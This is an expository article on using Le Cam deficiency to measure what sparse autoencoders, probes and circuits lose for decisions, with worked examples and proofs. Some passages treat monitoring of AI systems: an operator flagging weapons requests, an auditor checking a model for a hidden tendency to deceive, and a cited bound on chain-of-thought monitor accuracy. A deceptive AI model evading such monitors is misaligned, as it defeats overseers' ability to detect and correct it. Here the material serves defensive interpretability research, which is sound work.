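# Measuring what interpretability approximations lose for downstream decisions

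## Neural-network approximations and the decisions made from them

Le Cam deficiency, a quantity from mathematical statistics, measures how much worse decisions can become when one source of evidence replaces another. It is named after Lucien Le Cam, who set out the theory in 1964. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, routinely make such replacements. A large language model turns each piece of text into long lists of internal numbers that mean little to a person, so researchers replace them with something simpler, such as a short list of recognisable features, a single score, or a diagram of the parts that matter. People then use the simpler object to make decisions, such as whether to block a request or release a model. The simpler object omits some information, and Le Cam deficiency is one candidate for measuring how much that loss matters for those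 decisions.

### Activations and what replaces them

An activation is a number that a network computes between its input and its output. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The layers share a running vector called the residual stream (described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each layer takes in this vector and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the vector is the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. We write h for the vector at one layer and one token.

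The single entries of h are hard to interpret, because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses h in terms people may find easier to understand. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, go through the steps. An encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. This gives z, a much longer vector whose entries go by the name of latents, nearly all of them zero for any one input. A decoder multiplies z by a second matrix and adds another constant, which yields ĥ, a reconstruction of the original vector:

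z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty, α times the sum of the latents' absolute values. A larger α pushes more latents to zero, which Shu and colleagues warn may lose information. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values of k. For a vector of 4,096 entries, an autoencoder with eight times as many latents would have 32,768, of which perhaps 32 would be active. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

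Some loss is almost unavoidable with sparse autoencoders. A note in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about the quarrels between schools of interpretability, explains that the latent code z is more than large enough to copy the input h. Without pressure towards sparsity, an autoencoder could therefore reconstruct h almost perfectly, but this would make nothing easier to understand.

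A linear probe reduces a network's activation vector h to a single score that predicts a label. Researchers collect activations for inputs whose labels are known, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates the two groups. They usually use logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability. A good probe shows that the label can be predicted from h, but not that the network uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's difficulties that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

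A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph. Its nodes are components (attention heads, which move information between tokens, or the blocks that transform each token's vector) or features such as latents. Its edges record which nodes feed into which. One well-studied circuit completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability over a whole dataset, while others trace the path to a single answer.

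To measure a loss, we first have to specify what the person making the decision sees. With a sparse autoencoder, it might be all the latents, a few chosen ones, or the reconstruction, which cannot contain more information than the latents because the decoder computes it from them. With a probe, it might be the score or only a yes or no. This is harder to specify for a circuit, because a person could decide from the values its components take on a particular input, but the research often produces a diagram, which describes the network and not any one request.

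### An operator who flags harmful requests

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and employs an operator to catch requests for help with building weapons. The operator cannot be sure which requests are harmful and has to act on each one anyway. Decision theory has a small vocabulary for the situation:

- The *state*, written θ, is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends. Here it is whether the request is harmful or harmless.
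- The *actions* are the available choices, flag or pass.
- The *loss* is a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of state and action. Say that passing a harmful request costs 1, flagging a harmless one costs 0.2, and a correct choice costs nothing.
- The *risk* of a decision rule is its expected loss.
- The *reader* is the person, classifier or network that decides from the observation, with whatever limits it has.

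Suppose that, working from the activations, the operator misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The risk is then 0.05 when the request is harmful and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 when it is harmless. If the operator instead gets a few latents from a sparse autoencoder, the best rule available misses 20% of harmful requests with the same rate of false alarms. The risk rises by 0.15 for harmful requests and is unchanged for harmless ones. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, the average risk rises by 0.0015. The loss from switching to latents is therefore large if one looks at the worst state and small if one looks at the average, and the autoencoder does not determine which of them to use.

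The closest published work to this example concerns a controller that chooses whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) gave the controller the text of the governing policy and two on/off indicators, each recording whether one selected latent was active. Two of their cases for the small model SmolLM2 had the same policy and the same indicator values. One request concerned an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the loss based on human raters' scores was 0 for assisting and 0.525 for refusing. The other was for fabricated supporting documents, with a loss of 0.8 for assisting and 0.1 for refusing. Choosing the better action in each case would give an average loss of 0.05. Because the controller receives identical inputs,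 it has to treat both cases alike, and its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125.

Li and Shen picked that pair as an illustration after inspecting the data. Over 96 situations from policy areas left out of the fitting, the average penalty was smaller but still considerable. It was 0.1166 with one autoencoder and 0.1082 with another that differed only in its random starting point and training-data order. They measured the penalty against full knowledge of the situation, policy and evidence, not against the activations. Part of it may therefore come from distinctions that the model's activations had already lost, and part from keeping only two latents out of thousands and reducing each to on or off.

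### Auditing, debugging and steering

Flagging requests is a form of monitoring, which Sharkey and colleagues list first among the field's practical goals, followed by modifying a model's internal mechanisms and predicting its behaviour in new situations. The same terms apply to all three uses, but what they refer to differs in each.

When an auditor examines a model before release, the unknown state is a fact about the model, such as whether it has a tendency to deceive that ordinary testing does not reveal. The auditor can release the model, delay it or send it back for more training, and the evidence may be the labelled latents that became active during a set of test conversations. An engineer debugging a wrong answer wants to know which component produced it, and a circuit that omits that component leads the engineer to repair the wrong one.

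Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The action is the choice of latent and strength, and the unknown state is what that change will do to the model's output. When Anthropic amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge and fed the reconstruction back into its model Claude, the model brought the bridge into all its outputs, according to *Methodological disaster zone*. Interpretable latents are not necessarily good for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports on 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models, and found only a relatively weak association between how interpretable an autoencoder was and how well it worked for steering. An approximation's quality may therefore have to be stated relative to a class of decisions.

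### How much worse the decision can become

In all of these cases, we want to know how much worse a decision can become if the reader sees the approximation instead of the activations.

Replacing the activations h with the latents or the probe score cannot help an unlimited reader and may hurt. The encoder and the probe both compute their outputs from h, so anyone who has h can reproduce those outputs and apply whatever rule they would have applied to them. The same reasoning applies to the activations themselves. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proves that if the activations are a fixed function of everything the reader can already observe, then the best attainable risk from those observations is at least as low as from the activations. An unlimited operator could therefore work from the text of the request and ignore the network.

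A reader with limited ability can gain from an approximation even when it loses information. People look at activations because the network has already done work they would struggle to repeat, and they look at latents in the hope that a sparse, labelled list will make the remaining work easier. How often an approximation helps is an empirical question, and one large test was discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that latents would help classifiers in difficult conditions, such as when training examples are few or labels unreliable. The test used probes trained on latents for 113 datasets. Averaged over the datasets, these probes did worse than plain logistic regression in every regime tested.

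A bad result from latents can thus have several causes, which Li and Shen separate by comparing four risks: the lowest with full knowledge of the situation, the lowest for any rule that uses the restricted input, the lowest within a limited family of rules, and the risk of the fitted rule. With 16 on/off latents from Qwen2.5, scored automatically, these were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466. Missing information accounted for less than half of the gap between the first and last. The rest came from the limits of the fitted rule, and a more flexible or better-trained rule could have removed it without any change to the latents.

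### Two meanings of "unfaithful"

Researchers call an approximation unfaithful for two quite different faults. It may lose information about the input, or it may misdescribe the network's computation.

Li and Shen's two requests with identical indicators are an example of lost information. *Methodological disaster zone* uses "faithfulness" in this sense when it lists it among the problems of sparse autoencoders, meaning that they are always lossy. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use a related notion in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They replace the activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how well the model still predicts text. The later layers are in effect the reader in this test, and the decision is the next token. They say explicitly that their notion does not cover whether individual features have the meaning or causal role that people assign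 to them.

An approximation can match a function's outputs and still misdescribe how the function works. Olah (2025) gives a very small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note with preliminary results. The true function takes the absolute value of each entry of its input. Olah trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, to reproduce this function. On varied data, the transcoder learned the right mechanism, with one feature for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part. When Olah made a single data point recur in about 5% of the training examples, the transcoder learned a feature that activated on that one point and produced the answer for it, as though the original function had memorised the case. Such a feature lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy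 on the training data, but it misrepresents how the function works. Olah worries that a false mechanism may generalise differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah connects the fault to researchers' shift from modelling representations with sparse autoencoders to modelling computations with transcoders. A poor choice of features in a sparse autoencoder may make the network's computation hard to follow without giving anyone a false belief about what the activations contain. In a transcoder, a poor choice can give people a false belief about the computation itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps in between.

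An approximation can lose information or misdescribe the network's mechanism, and either fault can occur without the other. If the activations are scrambled with a reversible code, no information is lost and a reader with unlimited computing power can decide exactly as well as before, but the scrambled numbers explain nothing about the mechanism. A circuit diagram may describe the computation perfectly yet give the operator no information about the request that has just arrived. A score for lost information will therefore detect a misdescribed mechanism only if the mechanism is included in the state, as it is for an engineer who needs to know which component to repair.

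*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of circuits and similar explanations, informally defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation represents the true reasoning process behind a model's behaviour. On this account, the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, because safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others. This allows for a measure based on decisions.

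### An established theory and a proposed use

Le Cam's theory supplies such a measure, called the deficiency. Suppose the operator has only the latents and uses them to simulate activations, through a random procedure that does not depend on whether the request is harmful. If the simulated activations have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, for both harmful and harmless requests, the operator has lost nothing, because any decision rule for the real activations works equally well on the simulated ones. Otherwise, the deficiency is the smallest error that any such procedure can guarantee for both kinds of request. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026), a work on the economics of information, describes the deficiency in similar terms and uses it to study how much value a buyer could lose by replacing one data provider with another. The deficiency is useful because it limits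 how much worse the operator can do with the latents than with the activations in every decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, including problems nobody has thought of yet.

The mathematics behind this is decades old and undisputed. Using it to score sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits is a proposal, and no published study appears to have done so for any of them. Li and Shen cite Le Cam but deliberately take a narrower approach, with one fixed set of response strategies and one fixed loss. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) comes close by bounding the difference in accuracy between an ideal monitor with access to a model's internal state and one that sees only the model's written reasoning, but accuracy is also a single loss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by the decisions people make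 with them, using David Blackwell's earlier theory of when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision.

*Le Cam Distortion* (2025) applies the deficiency to transfer learning, the reuse of a model on data unlike the data that trained it. The paper describes a gap between the theory and its implementation. The definition refers to the best possible forger, whereas a program can search only a limited family of forgers and must estimate the remaining error with a proxy. Any resulting guarantee holds only if the search found a good enough forger and the estimate is sound.

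## How Le Cam deficiency is defined and computed

To measure how well latents can imitate activations, we need exact definitions of a source of evidence, an imitation and its error.

### Experiments and simulators

In this theory, an *experiment* is a source of evidence together with the probability of each observation in each state. We write A_θ for the distribution of experiment A's observations when the state is θ. *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist could count how many atoms decay in two hours, or time how long a million atoms take to decay. The state is the half-life in both experiments, but the first yields a count and the second a length of time.

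A simpler pair is easier to calculate with. Suppose a request is either harmful or harmless, and two instruments, H and Z, each report one of these words. H reports the state correctly with probability 0.9 and Z with probability 0.7:

| State | Probability that H reports "harmful" | Probability that Z reports "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.3 |

H stands in for a network's activations and Z for an approximation to them, although real activations and latents take far more than two values.

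The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. It equals half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of single outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

When the request is harmful, the probability of the report "harmful" is 0.9 under H and 0.7 under Z, so the distance between them is 0.2. The distance is also 0.2 when the request is harmless.

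A *simulator* is a random rule K that turns an observation x from one experiment into an imitation y of an observation from another. Mathematicians call it a Markov kernel. It consists of a probability K(y|x) for each pair, and these probabilities cannot depend on the state, because the person applying the rule does not know the state. If x comes from A_θ, the imitation y has the distribution

KA_θ(y) = Σ_x K(y|x) A_θ(x)

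If some simulator K makes KA_θ equal to B_θ in every state, then B is a *garbling* of A. For example, Z is a garbling of H because flipping H's report with probability 0.25 gives a report that is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, the same as Z. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a deterministic simulator, so the latents are a garbling of the activations.

### Blackwell's theorem

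A person with A can do at least as well as a person with any garbling of A, just as an unlimited reader with the activations can do at least as well as one with the latents. The converse is much harder to prove. By Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), A is at least as good as B for every loss and every prior (a probability for each state before any observation) if and only if B is a garbling of A. We can therefore establish a claim about infinitely many decision problems by checking whether a single table of probabilities K exists that garbles A into B.

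Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the converse for two states and left the general case open. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

A practical drawback of Blackwell's theorem is that most pairs of experiments are not comparable. Rauh and colleagues give a simple pair that we can read as two monitors. One never misses a harmful request but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while the other never flags a harmless request but misses 10% of harmful ones. Neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. The theorem also doesn't measure how much someone would lose by picking the wrong one.

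### The deficiency

Le Cam's idea was to look for the best imperfect imitation and measure its error. The deficiency of A with respect to B is

δ(A, B) = inf over simulators K of sup over states θ of TV(KA_θ, B_θ)

We find each simulator's largest error in imitating B across all states, then choose the simulator whose largest error is smallest. The infimum ("inf") and supremum ("sup") are the minimum and maximum when there are finitely many states and observations. The deficiency is zero when B is a garbling of A.

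The order of the two experiments matters. We already know that δ(H, Z) = 0, because flipping some of H's reports reproduces Z exactly. To find δ(Z, H), let a be the probability that the simulator outputs "harmful" when Z reports "harmful", and b the probability that it does so when Z reports "harmless". The imitation outputs "harmful" with probability 0.7a + 0.3b for harmful requests, where H would do so with probability 0.9. For harmless requests the probability is 0.3a + 0.7b, compared with H's 0.1. The two errors therefore add up to at least

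(0.9 − 0.7a − 0.3b) + (0.3a + 0.7b − 0.1) = 0.8 − 0.4(a − b)

Since a − b cannot exceed 1, the sum is at least 0.4, and the larger of the two errors is at least 0.2. Passing Z's report on unchanged (a = 1, b = 0) gives an error of 0.2 in both states, so δ(Z, H) = 0.2.

The same method gives each of the two monitors a deficiency of about 0.08 with respect to the other, so choosing one over the other raises the expected loss by at most about 0.08 in any decision problem with losses from 0 to 1.

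The deficiency is always below 1 when there are finitely many states. With n states, a simulator can ignore its input, pick a state uniformly at random and draw an observation from B's distribution for that state. It picks the true state with probability 1/n, so its error is at most 1 − 1/n. The largest possible deficiency is therefore 0.5 with two states and higher with ten.

Deficiencies also satisfy the triangle inequality δ(A, C) ≤ δ(A, B) + δ(B, C). If a researcher replaces activations with latents and then keeps only a few of the latents, the deficiency of the kept latents with respect to the activations is at most the sum of the deficiencies from the two steps.

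### Why the deficiency limits the loss in every decision

The theorem that connects this definition to decisions is the *randomization criterion*. One half of it is easy to prove. Suppose that K is the best simulator of B from A, and that someone with B follows a decision rule ρ. A person with A can observe x, use K to produce an imitation y, and do whatever ρ prescribes for y. Let r_θ(y) be the expected loss from following ρ after seeing y when the state is θ. This number lies between 0 and 1, and the difference between the two people's risks in state θ is

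Σ_y r_θ(y) [KA_θ(y) − B_θ(y)]

The sum is largest if r_θ(y) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the total variation distance between KA_θ and B_θ. It follows that

risk from A in state θ ≤ risk from B in state θ + δ(A, B)

This holds in all states at once, so it also holds for the average risk under any prior. Abraham and Nickl (2019), in *On statistical Calderón problems*, point out that it also holds for the minimax risk, the lowest worst-state risk that any rule can achieve. They study electrical imaging, which maps a body's interior from currents measured by electrodes on its surface. They prove their results for an idealised kind of measurement, then use a bound on the deficiency to extend them to a finite number of electrodes.

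The other half of the criterion is that no number smaller than δ(A, B) would do, because some decision problem attains the bound. Shvets (2026), in *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic*, gives a short proof for finite experiments, which we can describe as a game. One player chooses a simulator K. The opponent chooses a prior w over the states and a score f_θ(y) between 0 and 1 for each state and observation, and wins

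Σ_θ w_θ [Σ_y f_θ(y) B_θ(y) − Σ_y f_θ(y) KA_θ(y)]

Suppose the opponent moves after seeing K. Their best reply is to put all the prior probability on the state where the imitation is worst, and to give a score of 1 to the observations that K produces too rarely and 0 to the rest. The opponent's gain is then the simulator's largest total variation error over all states. The first player chooses K to minimize this gain, and the minimum is δ(A, B).

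The payoff is linear in K and in the products w_θ f_θ(y), and it depends on the opponent's choice only through these products. The minimax theorem therefore implies that neither player gains by moving second. So even if the opponent has to move first, they have a choice of w and f that wins at least δ(A, B) against every simulator.

This choice gives us a decision problem. The actions are to name one of B's possible observations, and the loss for naming y in state θ is 1 − f_θ(y). A person with B can name what they observed. A person with A needs a rule for choosing y from x, and any such rule is a simulator, so their average loss under w is at least δ(A, B) higher than that of the person with B. By the easy half of the criterion, the gap between the best rules is also at most δ(A, B).

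An ordinary decision problem attains the bound for H and Z. The two states are equally likely, and the loss is 1 for naming the wrong state and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to name the reported state, which gives an average loss of 0.1 with H and 0.3 with Z. The difference, 0.2, equals the deficiency.

Other problems can have a much smaller gap. With the operator's losses from the earlier example (1 for passing a harmful request and 0.2 for flagging a harmless one) and equally likely states, the best average loss is 0.06 with H and 0.1 with Z. The loss with Z is 0.1 because the operator does better to flag everything than to trust the reports. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the best policy is to pass everything with either instrument, so replacing H with Z doesn't increase the loss. The deficiency is 0.2 in all these cases because it is a property of the two experiments and doesn't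 depend on the losses or on how common harmful requests are.

### A factor of two between sources

Published values of the deficiency can differ by a factor of 2 because papers scale the distance differently. The definition above uses losses from 0 to 1 and total variation distance, which is half the L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences). *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) and Liese's *ϕ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* use the L1 norm without halving it, which would make δ(Z, H) equal to 0.4.

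Both conventions are correct if each is paired with the right range of losses. Van Rooyen and Williamson allow losses with absolute value up to 1. These span a range of 2, so the largest possible gap in risk is twice what it is for losses from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm gives it correctly. Jenčová (2011), in *Comparison of quantum binary experiments*, keeps losses non-negative and requires an L1 distance of at most 2ε, which agrees with the definition used here. Mariucci's survey halves the distance but states the main theorem for losses of absolute value up to 1 in one line and for losses from 0 to 1 in another, and only the second version fits the halved distance.

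### The finite case as a linear program

If the states and observations are finite in number and their probabilities are known, a computer can find the deficiency by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the simulator's probabilities K(y|x), the worst error t, and a shortfall e_θ(y) for each state and observation:

minimise t, subject to

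- K(y|x) ≥ 0, and Σ_y K(y|x) = 1 for every x
- e_θ(y) ≥ 0, and e_θ(y) ≥ B_θ(y) − Σ_x K(y|x) A_θ(x) for every θ and y
- Σ_y e_θ(y) ≤ t for every θ

The shortfall is the amount by which the simulator produces y too rarely in state θ. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total shortfall equals the total excess, and each equals the total variation distance. The third line requires t to be at least this distance in every state.

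For Z and H, this program has nine unknowns. The number grows quickly because K has an entry for every pair of observations. Li and Shen's controller with 16 on/off latents can receive 65,536 different patterns, and a simulator that turned these into patterns of 16 other latents would have more than four billion entries. Activations are continuous, so someone would have to divide them into cells before applying the program. When the probabilities are unknown, estimating them adds sampling error. Mariucci remarks that explicit computations of the deficiency are rare even in mathematical statistics.

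Bounding the deficiency from both sides is often easier than computing it directly. The worst error of any simulator is an upper bound, and the gap between the best average losses in any decision problem is a lower bound. For Z and H, passing the report on unchanged gives an upper bound of 0.2, and the problem of naming the state gives a lower bound of 0.2, so the deficiency is exactly 0.2.

Statisticians have used such bounds to measure what a summary loses. According to Shvets, Ib Skovgaard derived an upper bound on the deficiency caused by replacing a sample of n independent observations with its maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the sample most probable. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The question about latents is similar, but Skovgaard's calculation relies on a known family of distributions, which nobody has for a language model's activations.

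### A shortcut for two states

With only two states, we can read the deficiency off a pair of ROC curves. Suppose an operator flags requests based on experiment A. The false-alarm rate α is the proportion of harmless requests flagged, and ROC_A(α) is the highest proportion of harmful requests that any rule can catch at that rate, including rules that sometimes decide at random. Torgersen explains in *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* that any two two-state experiments with the same curve are equally good for every decision.

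Erik Torgersen had earlier shown how the deficiency appears on such curves, in *Comparison of experiments when the parameter space is finite* (1970). In the notation used here, δ(Z, H) is the smallest ε for which

ROC_Z(α + ε) + ε ≥ ROC_H(α) for every false-alarm rate α

where ROC_Z counts as 1 when α + ε exceeds 1. In other words, we move Z's curve to the left and upwards by equal amounts until no part of it lies below H's curve.

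Suppose a simulator imitates H from Z with an error of at most ε in both states. Any flagging rule for H then becomes a rule for Z whose false-alarm rate is at most ε higher and whose detection rate is at most ε lower. The best rule for Z must do at least as well, so ε must satisfy the inequality. Proving that the inequality is also sufficient requires showing that no decision problem with more than two actions has a larger gap. Jenčová credits this result to Torgersen as well.

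In the example, H's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 1), and Z's runs from (0, 0) through (0.3, 0.7) to (1, 1). The inequality is hardest to satisfy at the corner of H's curve, where α = 0.1 and H's value is 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the left side is ROC_Z(0.3) + 0.2 = 0.9, which is just enough. With ε = 0.19, it is ROC_Z(0.29) + 0.19, or about 0.87, which is too low. The shortcut gives 0.2, as before.

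Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same criterion in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, a paper on privacy. Their two states are whether a given person's record was in a dataset, and the observation is what an attacker sees after noise has been added. They prove that the required shift equals the largest gap, over all priors, between the lowest error probabilities that the two experiments allow. If a proportion π of requests is harmful, the lowest error probability is min(π, 1 − π, 0.1) for H and min(π, 1 − π, 0.3) for Z. The gap is 0.2 for any π between 0.3 and 0.7, and falls to zero once π is 0.1 or lower. Kaissis and colleagues compute the maximum on a grid of priors, which takes time proportional to the number of grid points, far less than solving a large linear program.

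The shortcut does not extend to three or more states, even if one applies it to every pair. Shvets gives a counterexample in which experiment A gives no information and experiment B perfectly identifies which of three states holds. For any two of the states, a simulator can guess between them with an error of 1/2. A single simulator for all three states can do no better than guess each with probability 1/3, for an error of 2/3. An auditor considering several possible defects in a model therefore cannot get the deficiency by checking them two at a time.

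### Averaging over states

The deficiency takes the worst state, however rare that state may be. If the prior π is known, we can average the error instead. The *weighted deficiency* is

δ_π(A, B) = min over K of Σ_θ π(θ) TV(KA_θ, B_θ)

The deficiency for a given prior limits the rise in average risk under that prior, for every loss between 0 and 1. Van Rooyen and Williamson use it to study features meant to serve many learning tasks. They show that it, too, is the solution of a linear program, and that its largest value over all priors is the ordinary deficiency.

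The weighted deficiency can be much smaller than the ordinary deficiency. When half of requests are harmful, δ_π(Z, H) is 0.2, the same as the ordinary deficiency, but when 1% are harmful, it is only about 0.0067. The best simulator for the 1% prior outputs "harmful" for a third of the requests that Z reports as harmful and for none of the others. It matches H exactly on harmless requests, but on harmful ones it outputs "harmful" only 23% of the time, compared with 90% for H. The weighted deficiency can therefore be small even when the simulator imitates H very poorly in a rare state, which is the state that matters to an operator looking for weapons requests.

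A further variant replaces total variation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure common in machine learning. For distributions P and Q, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), in bits. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018), in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies*, define the corresponding weighted deficiency as

min over K of Σ_θ π(θ) D(B_θ‖KA_θ)

They prove that if this quantity is at most ε and losses lie between 0 and 1, the best average risk from A exceeds that from B by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2). The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions in terms of their divergence.

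For Z and H with equally likely states, the Kullback–Leibler version is about 0.168 bits. The bound on the rise in risk is then 0.241, somewhat above the true maximum of 0.2. Because the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10. Above about 2.9 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since losses cannot rise by more than 1.

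### Why mutual information does not settle the matter

Experiments can also be ranked by mutual information, the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the state. If B is a garbling of A, then B never has more mutual information with the state than A does. The converse is false, because an experiment with more mutual information can still be worse for a particular decision.

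Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. There are two experiments, X₁ and X₂, each of which outputs 0 or 1:

| State | Probability that X₁ = 1 | Probability that X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

These probabilities give X₁ about 0.31 bits of mutual information with the state, and X₂ about 0.66 bits. Suppose an agent has two actions, one that earns 1 only in state 1 and another that earns 1 only in state 2. The best rule earns 1/2 on average with X₁ but only 3/8 with X₂, because much of the information in X₂ is about whether the state is 0, where the agent's choice makes no difference.

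The linear program gives δ(X₂, X₁) = 2/9, so X₂ is at an even larger disadvantage in some other decision problems. In the opposite direction, δ(X₁, X₂) = 1/3. Because both deficiencies are positive, neither experiment is a garbling of the other, which can't be seen from ranking them by mutual information.

Requiring more mutual information under every prior does not repair the ranking. Rauh and colleagues call an experiment that meets this requirement "more capable", and note that it is known not to guarantee better decisions. They present X₂ as more capable than X₁, but this particular claim is mistaken. If state 0 is impossible and the other two states are equally likely, X₁ carries about 0.46 bits and X₂ about 0.19.

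A different pair of instruments shows that one can provide more mutual information about the state than another and still lead to more errors. Instrument E correctly identifies whether a request is harmful in 60% of cases and returns a blank in the rest. Instrument H always answers and is right 90% of the time. When the two states are equally likely, E provides 0.6 bits and H about 0.53, and E also provides more under every other prior that leaves the state uncertain. But with equally likely states, someone who must name the state is wrong 20% of the time using E and 10% using H, and the deficiency δ(E, H) is 0.1. E has higher mutual information because its answers are certain whenever it gives one, but an operator who must decide on every request has to guess on the 40% that come back blank.

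## Choosing the states, losses and readers that the score covers

The deficiency compares two experiments that share a list of states. A language model has no such list, so anyone scoring an approximation first has to decide what the unknown fact is, which decisions matter and who will make them. These choices can change the same autoencoder's score from 0 to 1.

### Three kinds of state

The simplest choice of state is a fact about the input, such as whether a request is harmful. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2024) describes how any labelled prediction problem becomes an experiment of this kind. The label is the state, and the experiment consists of one distribution of inputs for each label. For our operator, these would be the distributions of activations over harmful and over harmless requests, and the randomness comes from which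 request arrives. The paper lists three things that such an experiment leaves out: how common each label is, the loss, and the set of predictors the user may choose from.

When the state is a fact about the input, latents are a garbling of activations. This means δ(activations, latents) is 0 for every autoencoder, and only δ(latents, activations) can exceed 0. Akdemir (2025), in *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability*, warns against drawing any conclusion from this zero, which holds for any representation, including one that discards everything.

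An auditor wants to know a fact about the model, such as whether its training included bad data. The observation might be the model's activations on a fixed set of test prompts. The probabilities must then describe how activations vary among all the models that developers might have trained with bad data, and among all those they might have trained without it. These probabilities are much harder to estimate here, because the audited model is only one sample. Someone would have to train many models of both kinds.

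The autoencoder's developers fitted it to the model's activations on a large body of text, so its weights carry information about the model that the activations on the test prompts may lack. If the auditor sees these weights along with the latents, neither experiment has to be a garbling of the other, and both deficiencies can exceed zero.

A state can also be an input together with an intervention, such as a prompt plus the replacement of one attention head's output with its average. The observation is then the output, for example the next token. The network's outputs form one experiment, and a circuit's outputs under matching interventions form the other. Neither set of outputs is computed from the other, so again both deficiencies can exceed zero. Akdemir notes that comparing passive observations does not certify anything about interventions, and that the specification has to include the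 interventions.

The definition fits this case awkwardly. A simulator can swap "yes" and "no", so a circuit that always gives the opposite of the network's answer has a deficiency of zero. We can prevent this by allowing only the simulator that passes the output on unchanged. The score is then the largest total variation distance between the circuit's output and the network's over all inputs and interventions. If the network always picks its most probable token, each state has only one possible output, and the error is the probability that the circuit gets it wrong, as in Akdemir's analysis of exact computations. A nearly correct output is then penalized as much as a nonsensical one. Someone also has to decide which intervention on the circuit matches which intervention on the network, and there are many ways to do this.

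The theory is most developed for facts about the input, and the rest of this section keeps to them.

### The hardest decision is exact reconstruction

People often don't know in advance what they will use latents for, so a score that covers every possible state and loss looks attractive. In 2014 van Rooyen and Williamson worked out what such a score would measure. They fix only the overall distribution of the data, which for us is the distribution of the activation vector h. The states, their prior probabilities, their relation to h, the actions and the loss can all vary. They ask how much the lowest achievable average risk can rise when the reader sees features computed from h (for us, the latents z) instead of h itself.

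For losses between 0 and 1, the largest possible rise is the least probability of reconstructing h wrongly:

largest rise in average risk = min over decoders D of P(D(z) ≠ h)

The decoder can be any rule, not only the one that came with the autoencoder, and any discrepancy at all makes a reconstruction wrong.

To prove the upper bound, suppose a decoder recovers the activation vector h from the latents z with error probability p. A reader who has only z can decode it and act as if the result were h. With probability 1 − p, they take the same action they would have taken from h, and otherwise their loss is at most 1 higher, so the average risk rises by at most p. To show that the bound can be attained, let the state be h itself, let the action be to name it, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong name. A reader who sees h never errs, while a reader who sees z errs at least as often as the best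 decoder, so the average risk rises by at least that decoder's error probability.

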